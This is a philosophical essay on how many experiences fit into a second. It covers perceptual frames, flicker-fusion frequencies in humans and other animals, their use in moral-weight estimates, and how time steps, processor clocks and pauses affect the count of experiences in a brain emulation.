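The shortest gap people can detect between two stimuli depends on the sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two clicks merge into one when they are less than 2 or 3 milliseconds apart, two taps on the skin at about 10 milliseconds and two flashes at about 20. If each of these gaps were the length of a frame, a second would contain at least 330 frames of hearing, 100 of touch and 50 of vision.

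People can tell which of two events came first only if the events are about 30 milliseconds or more apart, whichever sense they use. Some researchers take this as a sign that the senses share one timing mechanism. If they did, we might expect practice at judging order with one sense to improve performance with another, but Herzog and his co-authors point out that it doesn't always do so.

Even vision may not have a single rate, because different aspects of seeing seem to develop over different times. *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness* (2025) used patterns that flickered at different speeds to interfere with what people could see. Flicker at 4 Hz caused the longest delay before images broke through into awareness, 10 Hz interfered most with finding where something was, and 25 Hz most disrupted the perception of illusory shapes.

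Suppose that vision, hearing and touch each have ten frames a second. If all three update together, the person's overall perception changes ten times a second. If each sense updates a third of a cycle after the one before, overall perception changes 30 times a second, even though each sense still has only ten frames a second.

Whether this means more experiences depends on how we divide them. If an experience is everything someone perceives at once, the person has ten a second when her senses are in step and 30 when they aren't. If sight, hearing and touch have separate experiences, she has 30 either way. When the senses are out of step, both ways of counting give 30 a second, but each experience lasts about 33 milliseconds in the first and 100 milliseconds in the second, where three are going on at any time.

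Lack of synchrony also weakens the argument from gaps. Suppose three senses each produce experience for 40 milliseconds in every 100, with their cycles staggered by a third of a cycle. At least one sense is then on at every moment, so the person is never unconscious. Tye would count one unbroken experience, even though each sense keeps switching off.

### Why introspection doesn't settle it

In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Andrew Lee argues that hearing a siren rise in pitch doesn't give us direct evidence against frames, even though the sound has no noticeable steps. His argument doesn't depend on steps being too small to notice. He calls experiences like this one smooth, and contrasts them with gappy experiences, such as hearing three separate notes.

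Lee borrows the mathematical definition of continuity, which applies to functions. Let *p*(*t*) be the pitch that someone hears at each felt moment *t*. Her experience is continuous in pitch with respect to time if it meets two conditions:

1. The felt moments form a continuum, with further moments between any two.
2. Small enough changes in *t* produce changes in *p*(*t*) as small as we like. For every moment *t* and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that *p*(*s*) differs from *p*(*t*) by less than ε whenever *s* is within δ of *t*.

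Condition 1 is needed to exclude a case that satisfies condition 2, in which there are only three felt moments, one for each of three very different notes. If we choose a δ smaller than the distance between neighbouring moments, the only moment within δ of *t* is *t* itself, where the pitch differs by zero, so the three notes satisfy condition 2.

An experience is discrete in pitch with respect to time if each felt moment at which the listener hears a pitch has some distance around it that contains no other such moment. The three notes are discrete in this sense. Lee argues that a smooth experience could be discrete too, if it is what he calls contiguous, meaning that neighbouring moments always have the same pitch or neighbouring pitches. For example, if someone can hear only a finite number of pitches, numbered from the lowest, the sequence 4, 5, 5, 6 is contiguous, but 4, 6, 7 isn't because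 it skips pitch 5.

The contiguous sequence has steps but leaves nothing out, since there is no pitch between 4 and 5 that she could have heard. Lee thinks an experience is gappy when it is missing values that could have filled the gap. When a film runs too slowly, we notice the jumps because we can also see objects in the positions between. If there are no intermediate values to experience, we can't notice that any are missing.

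He adds that introspection may even support the discrete view. If a siren's rise were continuous, the listener would hear infinitely many pitches but could tell only finitely many apart, so introspection would reveal exactly 0% of the pitches she hears. This argument will persuade people who expect introspection to reveal most of our experience. Someone who thinks introspection is imprecise can accept the 0%, since a ruler with finitely many marks can still measure a continuous length.

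These definitions concern the structure of felt time, which Lee distinguishes from whether the brain processes behind an experience are continuous in clock time. A continuous brain process might produce an experience with discrete felt moments, and separate bursts of activity might produce an experience of unbroken change. So even if we could count ten felt moments in a stretch of experience by introspection, we couldn't tell from that whether they took one second or two.

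It is no easier to tell whether experience is continuous or discrete when someone watches a steady light. The light could look equally bright throughout a continuum of felt moments or at each of ten neighbouring ones, and the experience would be smooth either way.

### Temporal grain in integrated information theory

Integrated information theory offers a way to work out the length of an experience from the brain's physical organisation, without introspection. It measures how much the present state of a whole system constrains the system's past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. The value varies with the time step used to describe the system, such as one millisecond, 30 milliseconds or a second. According to the theory, the step that gives the highest value is the system's own temporal grain.

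In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) assume a grain of about 30 milliseconds for the human brain, whereas Tononi and Koch gave roughly 100 milliseconds for an experience. Comolatti and colleagues chose their value to agree with experiments on the perception of flicker and the order of events, which give figures between 10 and 60 milliseconds. They haven't calculated it, and their worked examples use networks of only seven units.

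They propose that some areas of the brain contain chains of neurons that pass along traces of recent events. At any moment, such a chain holds the last few sounds in order, and its present state is enough to produce the feeling of one sound giving way to another. In their view, a 30-millisecond experience therefore doesn't feel like an isolated instant. In their illustration, seven units with a grain of 30 milliseconds cover a felt present of 210 milliseconds, so someone can hear a short series of notes in an experience that lasts 30 milliseconds.

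If these experiences followed one another without overlapping, a second would contain about 33 of them, each with much the same content as the last. But Comolatti and colleagues also say that, in principle, a new structure arises at every tick of physical time, for example every picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Each structure is based on roughly the preceding 30 milliseconds of brain activity. Because neurons change much more slowly than that tick, the experiences at many successive ticks would be identical or nearly so.

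This brings back the problem of overlapping stretches. If we count only experiences that share no brain activity, a second contains about 33, but the starting point of the series is again arbitrary. If we count one experience at every tick, a second contains a trillion. Page distinguishes experiences by their content and would count the identical ones as a single experience. Bayne also distinguishes them by when they occur, and so would count them separately.

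## What flicker tests say about flies and other animals

The experiments on perceptual frames relied on people reporting what they saw. For other animals, the best-studied measure of the speed of perception is the critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF), the rate in cycles per second (Hz) above which a blinking light looks steady. In 2020 Jason Schukraft wrote two reports for the research organisation Rethink Priorities on whether some animals experience more in a second than humans do. He collected CFF values for 70 species, from cane toads at about 7 Hz to honeybees at 200 Hz.

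### How researchers find an animal's limit

One method is to train the animal. For *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016), Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues caught pied flycatchers, small birds that hunt insects in flight, and showed each bird two lamps, one that flickered at 40 Hz and one that looked constant. The birds earned mealworms by approaching the correct lamp. The researchers raised the flicker rate in steps of 20 Hz until the bird failed, then went back and raised it in steps of 5 Hz and finally 1 Hz. To pass a step, a bird had to choose correctly four times out of five.

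The researchers repeated the test at several levels of brightness, because an animal's limit is lower in dim light. The best of the eight flycatchers reached 146 Hz, and the average was 138 Hz. A bird choosing at random would get at least four out of five right about 19% of the time, so the average is more reliable than the highest result.

The other method needs no training. Researchers record the electrical response of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, while a lamp flashes faster and faster. In *Multiple rod layers increase the speed and sensitivity of vision*, a study of reef fish, each flash lasted 10 milliseconds and the rate rose from 5 to 95 Hz in steps of 5. The fish's limit was the rate at which the retina's response stopped following the flashes. The response is hard to distinguish from background noise at higher rates, so the researchers calculated how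 much of the signal repeated at each frequency.

Electrical recordings often give higher flicker limits than tests on trained animals do. Recordings from pigeons' eyes reached about 140 Hz, but trained pigeons could detect flicker only up to about 75 Hz. Boström and colleagues explain that the recordings leave out a later stage at which nerve cells add up signals over time, which smooths out fast flicker. People lose information in a similar way. According to *Model of parafoveal chromatic and luminance temporal contrast sensitivity*, nerve cells early in the visual system respond to flicker too fast for us to see.

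Researchers still dispute where the flashes merge. *Evaluating Letter Recognition, Flicker Fusion, and the Talbot-Plateau Law using Microsecond-Duration Flashes* describes recordings from macaques in which the optic nerve followed flashes up to about 60 Hz, but the visual cortex never followed them above 34 Hz. Another researcher found that monkeys stopped seeing flicker at close to 34 Hz, which suggests that the flashes merge in the cortex. But recordings from two human patients suggested that they merge in the retina, and *Rat superior colliculus encodes the transition between static and dynamic vision modes* links the merging to a structure in the midbrain. Schukraft's list gives macaques a CFF of 95 Hz, so the lower figures may depend as much on the lights used as on the monkeys.

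An electrical recording therefore gives an upper limit on the flicker that an animal could see. Still, the measured value may depend less on the method than on the species. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013) compared 34 vertebrate species in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* and found no correlation between the method used and the value it gave.

### From turtles to blowflies

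Most of the values below come from Schukraft's list. He explains in the second report, Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, that he left out the blowfly's value because it was very high and came from a 1949 paper in German that he found difficult to check.

| Animal | CFF (Hz) | Ratio to a human at 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
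| Rainbow trout | 27 | 0.45 |
| American cockroach | 42.5 | 0.7 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Fruit fly | 80 | 1.3 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 2 |
| Tsetse fly | 145 | 2.4 |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 | 2.4 |
| Honeybee | 200 | 3.3 |
| Blowfly | 265 | 4.4 |

CFF varies between fly species. Mogensen's range of 200 to 350 Hz for flies and some other insects fits the blowfly, but the fruit fly's CFF is closer to ours than to the blowfly's. Other related animals also differ widely. Salmon have a CFF of about 72 Hz, more than twice that of trout. CFF can even vary within a species, from 42 Hz in young cuttlefish to 24 Hz in adults.

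Healy and colleagues found that vertebrates tended to have higher flicker limits if they were small, had a fast metabolism and lived in bright light. Fast vision uses energy, and it is worth having only if an animal can react to what it sees. A large animal takes longer to turn, so it gains less from seeing a change early. An active hunter may need fast vision to track its prey. One species of tiger beetle has to keep stopping during a chase to find its prey again, because its vision is too slow to follow the movement.

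Some of the listed values are probably too low, because researchers didn't always use bright enough lights. Earlier tests had put the budgerigar's limit at around 70 Hz, but when Boström, Haller and colleagues trained budgerigars at several brightness levels, one bird reached 93 Hz (*The flicker fusion frequency of budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) revisited*, 2016).

### Differences between people

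The human figure of 60 Hz is also a simplification. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, tested 88 people aged 18 to 35 with a small lamp inside a blacked-out viewing tube. Each person turned a dial until the flashes merged, then turned it down from 65 Hz until they saw flicker again. Finally, they looked at 50 lights flashing in random order at ten rates around their own limit, and said whether each was steady. The limit on this last test was the rate at which a person saw flicker 80% of the time. Limits ranged from 34 to 61 Hz, with a mean of about 50.

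These differences were fairly stable. Forty-nine people took the tests in three sessions, and about 80% of the variation in the results came from differences between people. Haarlem and colleagues compare the spread among people to the spread among closely related species that live in different light levels or hunt prey of different speeds.

If CFF were the number of experiences someone has in a second, the person at 61 Hz would have nearly 1.8 times as many as the person at 34 Hz. An hour-long headache would give her nearly 1.8 times as many painful experiences, yet few people would give her priority for painkillers because of a flicker test. If her whole mind ran that much faster, we might also expect her to do better on cognitive tests. *Assessing the Relationship Between the Flicker Test and Cognitive Performance* describes the link between flicker limits and standard cognitive tests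 as unclear.

The limit also changes within one person. Boström and colleagues put it at around 50 to 100 Hz for humans, depending on the size of the light. According to *Assessing Critical Flicker Fusion Frequency*, people can detect flicker as fast as 2,000 Hz while their eyes jump quickly from one point to another, when successive flashes land on different parts of the retina. Their experience doesn't speed up thirtyfold during these eye movements, so a higher flicker limit doesn't always mean faster experience.

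### Four times the flicker, four times the moments?

Suppose the fly at the lamp has a CFF of 240 Hz and the human has one of 60. The ratio is 4, so it is tempting to conclude that the fly has four times as many moments in the second as the human does. The ratio already depends on which human we choose. Compared with the people at the two ends of Haarlem's range, the fly would have about seven times as many moments as one and four times as many as the other. But even if we settle on 60 Hz, the conclusion needs three further claims:

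1. The fly is conscious.
2. The fly's flicker limit sets the pace of its experience as a whole, so that four times the limit means four times the pace.
3. This pace is a number of experiences per second.

**Consciousness.** A flicker test can't show that a fly is conscious. As Schukraft points out, a simple robot that processes visual information also has a CFF, and it might be higher than ours. This gives us no reason to think the robot has fast experiences, or any at all. Researchers can train bees to respond to flicker, but that doesn't settle the question either, because someone who doubts that bees are conscious can accept that they learn.

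Even if a fly is conscious, its eyes might be much faster than its experience. Flies seem to start tracking and chasing things according to simple, built-in rules, so fast vision could help a fly pursue a mate even if the fly was never conscious of the extra detail. Similarly, when we touch a hot stove, a reflex pulls our hand back before we feel any pain.

The speed of vision can also change while the pace of experience stays the same. Schukraft asks us to imagine watching a fly in a bright room and then dimming the lights. Our flicker limit drops and the fly becomes harder to follow, but its buzz doesn't change pitch and the rest of the world doesn't seem to speed up. He therefore compares species by the highest limit each can reach in any light. This avoids the problem of dim light, but the highest limit can also depend on things that affect only the eye. Healy and colleagues report that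 swordfish raise their flicker limit by heating their eyes, and it would be strange if this made their whole mental life run faster.

How much faster one animal is than another can also depend on which sense is measured. A honeybee's CFF is 2.5 times a fruit fly's. But in experiments described by Rethink Priorities, fruit flies could detect a gap of 33 milliseconds between the arrival of two smells, while honeybees could use a gap of only 6 milliseconds, which makes the bee 5.5 times as fast by smell. The smell experiments weren't identical, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but anyone who wants a single pace for the bee has to decide how to combine the senses.

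Seeing that a light flickers doesn't require a separate experience of each flash, just as hearing ten clicks doesn't require ten experiences. The broken-line experiments suggest that people whose eyes can detect flicker at around 60 Hz may have only two or three perceptual frames a second.

Even if perception did come in very short frames, a CFF of 60 Hz would imply at least 120 frames a second, not 60. A camera taking 60 brief pictures a second would catch a lamp that blinks 60 times a second at the same point in every cycle, so the lamp would look steady. To catch both the bright and the dark part of each cycle, the camera would need to take at least 120 pictures a second.

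The ratio between a fly's flicker limit and a human's might match the ratio between their frame rates, even though the limits themselves aren't frame rates. If a human has 2.2 frames a second and a fly has four times as many, the fly has 8.8. This assumes that the fly's frames are shorter than ours by the same factor that its flicker limit is higher, but a flicker test doesn't measure how long frames last.

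Schukraft defines a faster pace as more "subjective moments" in a given amount of clock time, which seems to make the third claim true by definition. But when a reader asked him online whether the pace was a frequency, meaning a number of experiences per second, he replied that he didn't know. He saw arguments both for and against the idea that experiences can be counted. Even if they can, he thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if humans had exactly 60 a second. So his reports are better read as being about how long a second feels to an animal, leaving open how many experiences that second contains.

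### Schukraft's estimates

In the first report, Schukraft estimated a roughly 70% chance that species differ in the pace of their experience by a morally relevant amount. He counted a difference as morally relevant if some animals spend at least half their waking lives at a pace at least twice as fast as that of some others.

He reached this figure partly by way of humans, who often say that time slowed down during a car crash or some other emergency. Schukraft gave a 45% chance that people's pace of experience really does change in some circumstances. If it does, he thought it 90% likely that species differ too, since evolution could have set different paces for different ways of life. If it doesn't, he thought there was still a 55% chance that they differ. The overall chance is

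0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.71.

CFF is one of 13 possible signs of pace that he considered. Others include how quickly an animal makes decisions and how closely its nerve cells are packed, since signals between close neighbours arrive sooner. Several of these signs suggest a fast pace in songbirds, which have densely packed brains and fast eyes. Songbirds can also hear details of timing three to five times finer than we can. Zebra finches use calls with patterns that repeat every two milliseconds or less, and people who study birdsong often slow recordings down to hear the detail.

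Schukraft concluded that songbirds and honeybees probably have between two and ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans. But he cautioned that songbirds might just be better at processing song. A fluent speaker can likewise follow fast speech that a learner can't, and we don't suppose that time passes more slowly for the fluent speaker.

The second report examines whether CFF is a good guide to these differences. The main argument in its favour is that an animal with fast vision may need a fast mind to make use of it. A ground squirrel that spots a hawk has to judge whether the hawk has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow in time and which alarm call to give. If each second felt longer, the squirrel would have more time to decide. A tsetse fly has slightly faster eyes, but if its behaviour is mostly fixed, it would gain little from extra time to think. The benefit to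 squirrels makes it more likely that they evolved a faster pace of experience, but doesn't show that they did.

Experiments on people give mixed results about whether faster vision goes along with a change in felt duration. In one, lights seemed to flicker more slowly to people who were getting ready to reach for something, and these people were also better at detecting letters shown in quick succession, as we would expect if the two went together. In another, an unexpected picture in a series of repeated ones seemed to last longer than the others, but a light flickering at the same time didn't seem to slow down.

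In the best-known experiment, 20 people fell 31 metres into a net. They estimated that their own falls had lasted 36% longer than other people's. During the fall, each person watched a display of rapidly alternating digits, which they could have read only if their vision had sped up, and it hadn't. If the fall really felt longer, then felt duration can change without any change in the flicker limit, which counts against using CFF. But the researchers thought that fear had produced richer memories, which made the fall seem longer afterwards. In that case the pace of experience never changed, and the experiment is no evidence against CFF. Schukraft adds that the participants knew they were safe and that nobody asked them whether time had seemed to slow down.

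He also doubts that anything as simple as CFF could measure the pace of experience, because the brain seems to have no single clock. *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception* describes the recent view that different brain areas keep time in their own ways, and that intervals shorter than a second involve different areas from longer ones. If so, one part of an animal's mind might be fast and another slow.

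Assuming that species differ, Schukraft gave a 55% chance that CFF roughly tracks the differences under ideal conditions. Multiplying this by the 71% chance that they differ gives about a 39% chance that both are true.

This figure doesn't apply to the fly at the lamp, because Schukraft's ideal conditions were comparisons between mammals or birds that are active by day and rely mainly on sight. He gave only a 1% chance that CFF tracks the pace of experience under all conditions, again assuming that species differ. The 39% is also only for rough agreement. CFF could rank animals correctly even if an animal with twice our limit had a pace only slightly faster than ours. Rethink Priorities' *Research summary* suggests that a leatherback turtle might experience the world as if sped up four times, which matches the ratio between our limit and the turtle's, but the second report warns against such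 exact conversions.

### Using CFF in moral weights

Both reports belong to a series on moral weight, which aims to help people divide money between charities that help different animals. Schukraft treats the value of an experience as its intensity multiplied by how long it feels, so the pace of an animal's experience scales the value of all its pleasures and pains. Suppose a human and a honeybee each have a pain of intensity 3 for one second. If the bee has two to ten times as many subjective moments in that second, its pain comes to 6 to 30 units, compared with 3 for the human. This assumes that a pain matters more if it feels longer, which Mogensen disputes.

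The choice of measure affects which animals rank highest. People often compare species by number of nerve cells or another measure of brain size, which puts elephants far above honeybees (about one million nerve cells), but measures of pace tend to favour honeybees. Schukraft suggested that we might give the two kinds of measure equal weight, and that donors should, other things being equal, look for ways to help songbirds and honeybees. But he warned against using CFF values directly in estimates of how much good a charity does.

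Discounting the values for uncertainty isn't enough. The pied flycatcher's CFF is 2.4 times ours. If there is a 39% chance that a second of its pain counts for 2.4 times as much as a second of ours, and a 61% chance that the two count the same, then a second of its pain is worth, on average, about 1.6 seconds of human pain.

We could equally use a second of the flycatcher's pain as the fixed unit, instead of a second of human pain. Then there is a 39% chance that a second of human pain counts for only 0.41 units and a 61% chance that it counts for one. The average is about 0.77, which makes a second of the flycatcher's pain worth about 1.3 seconds of ours. The result differs from the first calculation only because the unit has changed, since the probabilities are the same. A charity that wants a single number needs a reason to choose one unit over the other, and the two animals' flicker limits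 don't provide one.

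## What a brain emulation's steps, speed and pauses do to the count

A flicker test gives only indirect evidence about the pace of a fly's mind. An emulation's pace is easier to find out, because the people running the emulation choose it. But the program updates the simulated brain at one rate, the brain's activity unfolds at another, and the processor ticks at a third. Each rate gives a different count of experiences for the second at the lamp.

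### States, rules and time steps

A brain simulation stores a list of numbers called its state, which might include the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every connection. An update rule calculates the next state from the current one, and the time step is the amount of simulated time between them. The program applies the rule repeatedly to simulate seconds or days of brain activity.

In a common model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, incoming signals raise or lower the neuron's voltage, which otherwise drifts back to a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a signal to the neurons it connects to, and resets. When no signals are coming in, the simplest update rule is

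new *v* = *v* − *v* × (Δ*t* / τ)

Here *v* is the voltage above the resting level, Δ*t* is the time step, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. If *v* is 10 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds and the step is 0.1 milliseconds, one update removes 10 × 0.1/20 = 0.05 millivolts and leaves 9.95.

If we halve the step, the first update leaves 9.975 millivolts and the second leaves 9.95006. The program now needs two updates instead of one to cover the same 0.1 milliseconds, but the simulated neuron's voltage ends up the same to within a ten-thousandth of a millivolt.

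Steps of 0.1 milliseconds give 10,000 updates per simulated second. With a speed-up factor of 1,000, the emulation at the lamp gets through 10 million updates in the clock second. Steps of 0.05 milliseconds would give 20 million. If every update were an experience, a programmer could double the number of the emulation's painful experiences by changing one setting, while its simulated brain did the same things as before. (Tiny differences in voltage can grow during a long run, but they make the brain's activity slightly different, not twice as plentiful.)

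The brain sets a maximum length for the steps but no minimum. With 50-millisecond steps, the rule above would remove 25 millivolts from a voltage of 10 millivolts and leave −15, but a leaking neuron's voltage doesn't fall past zero. Programmers choose among steps that are short enough by weighing accuracy against the amount of computation.

We also can't tell from the number of updates whose brain is being simulated. A simulated fly and a simulated human, each run at its natural speed in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, both have 10,000 updates a second. Some programs have no time step shared by all neurons. An event-driven simulation recalculates a neuron only when a signal reaches it, so it never updates the whole brain at once.

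### From ten frames to ten thousand

Perceptual frames would be a better unit, because they would depend on the brain and not on the program. If humans have ten frames a second, the emulation has ten per simulated second and 10,000 per second of clock time. Each frame covers 100 milliseconds of simulated time, contains 1,000 updates and lasts 0.1 milliseconds by the clock. Halving the time step would double the updates in each frame to 2,000 but leave the number of frames at 10,000.

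This count assumes that the emulation is conscious and that human perception comes in frames. It also depends heavily on the human frame rate. If a frame lasts 450 milliseconds, like the windows in the broken-line experiments, the emulation has only about 2,200.

Another assumption is that the simulation copies whatever ends one frame and starts the next. If a frame ends when the brain's analysis settles on an interpretation, as Herzog and colleagues think, a faithful simulation will reproduce that. If the ending depends on something the program leaves out, perhaps the brain's electromagnetic field, the emulation might have frames at a different rate or none.

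Finally, the frames have to get shorter as the brain speeds up. Geoffrey Lee's view that an experience occupies the same interval as its underlying process supports this, since that process takes only 0.1 milliseconds in the emulation. There is little reason to expect that an experience must last 100 milliseconds by the clock in every kind of mind, because the evidence for that duration comes from brains, whose neurons are slow. If there were such a limit, the emulation could have only ten separate experiences in the second, each covering 100 seconds of simulated life.

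### What a processor's clock does

Raising the processor's clock speed is one way to speed up an emulation. The clock is an electrical signal that ticks at regular intervals. At each tick, small memory units called registers send out their numbers as signals, which pass through logic gates. The results then wait at the next registers until the next tick.

Suppose the signals take 0.4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to get through the gates. If the clock ticks every nanosecond, the chip is active for 0.4 nanoseconds and idle for 0.6. If it ticks every half a nanosecond, the idle time falls to 0.1 nanoseconds, but the signals don't travel any faster.

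A reader of Mogensen's argument objected that, apart from small effects of temperature and voltage, slowing a chip's clock only adds waiting time, which matters no more than a period of unconsciousness. If this is right, running a simulated toothache at half the clock speed doesn't double the clock time the emulation spends in pain. The chip works for 0.4 nanoseconds per tick in both runs, and both runs take the same number of ticks.

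The objection doesn't cover speeding up an emulation with faster gates or more processors running at once, which reduce the time the work takes. A faster clock alone could produce the whole 1,000-fold speedup only if the slower chip spent at least 99.9% of its time waiting.

It also assumes that experience stops while the chip waits. During the wait, the circuits still hold the voltages that encode the simulated brain's state. Builes and Impagnatiello think that a person's physical state at an instant is enough for an experience. Someone who extends this to computers would have to say that the emulation can be in pain throughout the wait. Builes and Impagnatiello's reply that a frozen brain may be impossible doesn't apply to chips, because engineers can hold a chip's stored numbers fixed for as long as they like.

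The philosopher Derek Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, gives a reason to doubt that stored numbers are enough for experience. Neurons act directly on one another, but data in a computer's memory do nothing until the processor loads them, changes them and stores them again. Shiller suggests that consciousness might require parts that bring about their own changes, although he is ambivalent about most of the requirements he discusses. This requirement would rule out experience while the numbers wait to be processed, and might also rule it out during processing, since the processor makes all the changes.

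If experience stopped at every wait, then by Tye's rule an emulation on a chip that ticks two billion times a second could have two billion experiences at the lamp. It would have only one if the chip never waited.

Perhaps short waits don't interrupt experience. A pianist is still playing during the rests in a piece, but not if she leaves for a week between two notes. If experience is an activity like playing, whether it continues through a wait depends on how long the wait is compared with the activity around it.

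### A thousand-year pause

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) quotes two questions about much longer waits from a draft of Shiller's *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025). If we pause a computation for 1,000 years partway through an experience, does the experience last throughout the pause, or does the subject feel nothing during it? And if a computer's clock ticked only once every 1,000 years, would its experiences come and go with the ticks?

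Suppose an emulation has toothache, and an operator pauses it halfway through a simulated second and restarts it 1,000 years later. It continues from the stored state, remembers no gap and reports one second of pain. If the pain went on during the pause, an act that looked merciful caused 1,000 years of suffering. It would also be hard to say what was suffering, since the stored state could have been saved on a disk or printed on paper. Campero and colleagues similarly compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the algorithm on a wall, which preserves the order of the steps but doesn't carry them out.

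More plausibly, the emulation feels nothing while paused. In that case, its one second of pain comes in two halves, 1,000 years apart. Tye would count two experiences in this run and only one in an uninterrupted run, although the emulation couldn't tell which kind of run it was in.

The pause is a harder problem for people who think every experience has a minimum length. Suppose a frame takes 100 simulated milliseconds, and the operator pauses the emulation halfway through its first one. As with the fetus, whether the emulation was already conscious depends on whether the frame is ever completed, but here a stranger could decide 1,000 years later whether to resume it.

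The restarted brain goes through the same states it would have gone through without a pause, and nothing in those states marks the beginning of a frame. This counts against a reply that a defender could give, that the pause destroys the unfinished frame and a new one begins at the restart.

A computer that makes one update every 1,000 years raises the same difficulties at every step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it needs ten million years to simulate one second, and one million years for a 100-millisecond frame. If each update takes a microsecond of work, the processor is active for only 10 milliseconds per simulated second. A one-second toothache in simulated time therefore lasts 10 milliseconds if we count only the time when the processor is working, and ten million years from start to finish. Similarly, a game of chess by post can last three years although the players spend only ten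 hours on it. We don't need to decide how long the game really was, but we do need to know which length to use for a pain if its badness depends on its length.

Anyone who says that a nanosecond's wait is part of the experience but a 1,000-year wait is not has to explain the difference. One possible explanation, drawn from the pianist example, is the length of the wait relative to the work. In an ordinary chip the wait may be about as long as the work, while in the very slow computer it is about 30 quadrillion times as long. But we could lengthen the wait gradually, and no point along the way seems to be where experience starts to break up. Schwitzgebel and Nelson would expect some cases in the middle to have no definite answer.

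As Shiller notes, operating systems routinely pause a program, save its state and resume it later. In his 2025 paper, he considers the clusters of chips that run large language models, which interweave the computations for many chat responses. If each computation would be conscious when run alone, Shiller sees two coherent views of the cluster, that it can contain many minds or that it contains at most one. Two emulations could similarly take turns on one processor, an update at a time. On the first view, there are two series of experiences, each with gaps while the other emulation runs. On the second, there is at most one series, and it is unclear whether it would include either emulation's toothache.

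People might also have financial reasons to run emulations slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that slowing an emulation cuts the cost of computing, but not the cost of the memory that holds its state. If computing costs $10 an hour at human speed and memory costs $1 an hour, half speed cuts the hourly total from $11 to $6, and a hundredth of human speed cuts it to $1.10, after which slowing further saves almost nothing. If emulations ran at very different speeds, some might live whole lifetimes in the time others took to begin a single thought.

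### When timing is part of the computation

Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on computation might say pauses can't matter. The standard mathematical models of computers specify the order of the steps but not how long each takes, and a 1,000-year pause doesn't change the order.

Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, argue that timing can be part of a computing task. Their example is Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a games console with no dedicated memory for storing the picture. A beam drew the picture on the television screen one line at a time, taking 63.6 microseconds per line. The program had to change the graphics partway through each line, just before the beam reached the right half of the screen. If it produced the correct graphics too early or too late, the maze came out wrong. A faster console alone wouldn't have been enough, because the program could still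 change the graphics too early.

One objection is that we could describe this task without mentioning duration, by treating the time of each output as part of the answer. The program would then have to compute the pair "this graphic, at this time". Ritchie and Klein reply that knowing when the graphic should appear doesn't explain how the machine reliably produces it at that time. The explanation has to mention the speed of the actual hardware.

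They suggest that the brain could also be a computer with deadlines, because it has to respond to a world that keeps changing while it computes. But a deadline depends on something outside the computer. If an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a brain controlled a real arm, a movement that took a fifth of a second would take more than three minutes of its simulated life, and it would be hopeless at catching a ball. If it lived in a simulated world that sped up, slowed down and stopped along with it, it could meet every deadline, however long the operator paused them both. It would be odd if its toothache stopped during a pause when it was watching a real lamp but continued when the lamp was simulated.

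Ritchie and Klein discuss how to explain what computers do, and they don't claim that a computation loses its experience if it happens late. Campero and colleagues interpret Ritchie and Klein's argument to mean that we need a richer account of computation, one that still allows for digital minds.

We could rule out consciousness in a very slow emulation only if we also claimed that experience requires particular lengths of clock time. That claim would count against fast emulations too. If feeling anything requires neurons to influence one another over milliseconds, the emulation at the lamp is not conscious, because everything in it happens 1,000 times too quickly. It would then have no frames in the second instead of 10,000.

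### The objection that consciousness is analog

All these counts assume that a digital emulation could have experiences. Arvan and Maley argue in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* that it might have no coherent ones, because consciousness appears to be analog.

They call a device "analog" if it represents one magnitude by another, whether or not those magnitudes vary continuously. An old-fashioned thermometer, for example, represents a higher temperature by a taller column of liquid. A digital device represents a number by its digits, and the digits of a larger number needn't be physically larger. In binary, seven is 0111 and eight is 1000. If a chip stores each 1 as a high voltage and each 0 as a low one, it stores seven with three high voltages and eight with only one.

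The brain seems to be at least partly analog. For instance, neurons in the inner ear fire faster as a sound gets louder. Arvan and Maley think experience seems analog too, since the loudness we hear comes in degrees that rise with the sound.

The argument relies on panpsychism, the view that consciousness, or some simple form of it, is a basic feature of the physical world. In the most common version, human experiences are made of simple qualities of very small physical things. A brain could combine these qualities into an experience of rising loudness by steadily increasing some physical magnitude. In a digital chip, voltages jump up and down as the number they encode rises, so the qualities would be scrambled. They might form a coherent experience for a moment, but only by chance. The emulation would have no toothache to count, although its chips would still contain whatever simple experiences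 all matter has.

Shorter time steps wouldn't answer the objection, which is about how the computer stores each number. Analog quantities can also change in steps, as when sand falls through an hourglass a grain at a time. The objection might not apply to an emulation built from circuits whose voltages rose and fell with the quantities they represented, even if it ran 1,000 times faster than a brain.

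Arvan and Maley say that their conclusion depends on panpsychism and that the extent to which brains are analog is disputed. Someone who isn't a panpsychist can ask, as Campero and colleagues do, whether analog signals are just the brain's way of carrying out functions that digital circuits could carry out too. *Non-analogical panpsychism*, a reply to their article, holds that AI may be conscious and that their argument depends partly on how we distinguish analog from non-analog and define coherent consciousness.

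A digital simulation also has some magnitudes of the right kind. When a sound gets louder, the simulated neurons fire more often. Each firing is a physical event in the computer, so the number of these events rises too. Arvan and Maley could reply that such events are too far removed from basic physical magnitudes like mass and charge. But a real neuron's firing rate is also some way removed from them, so they would need to explain why only the brain's version counts.

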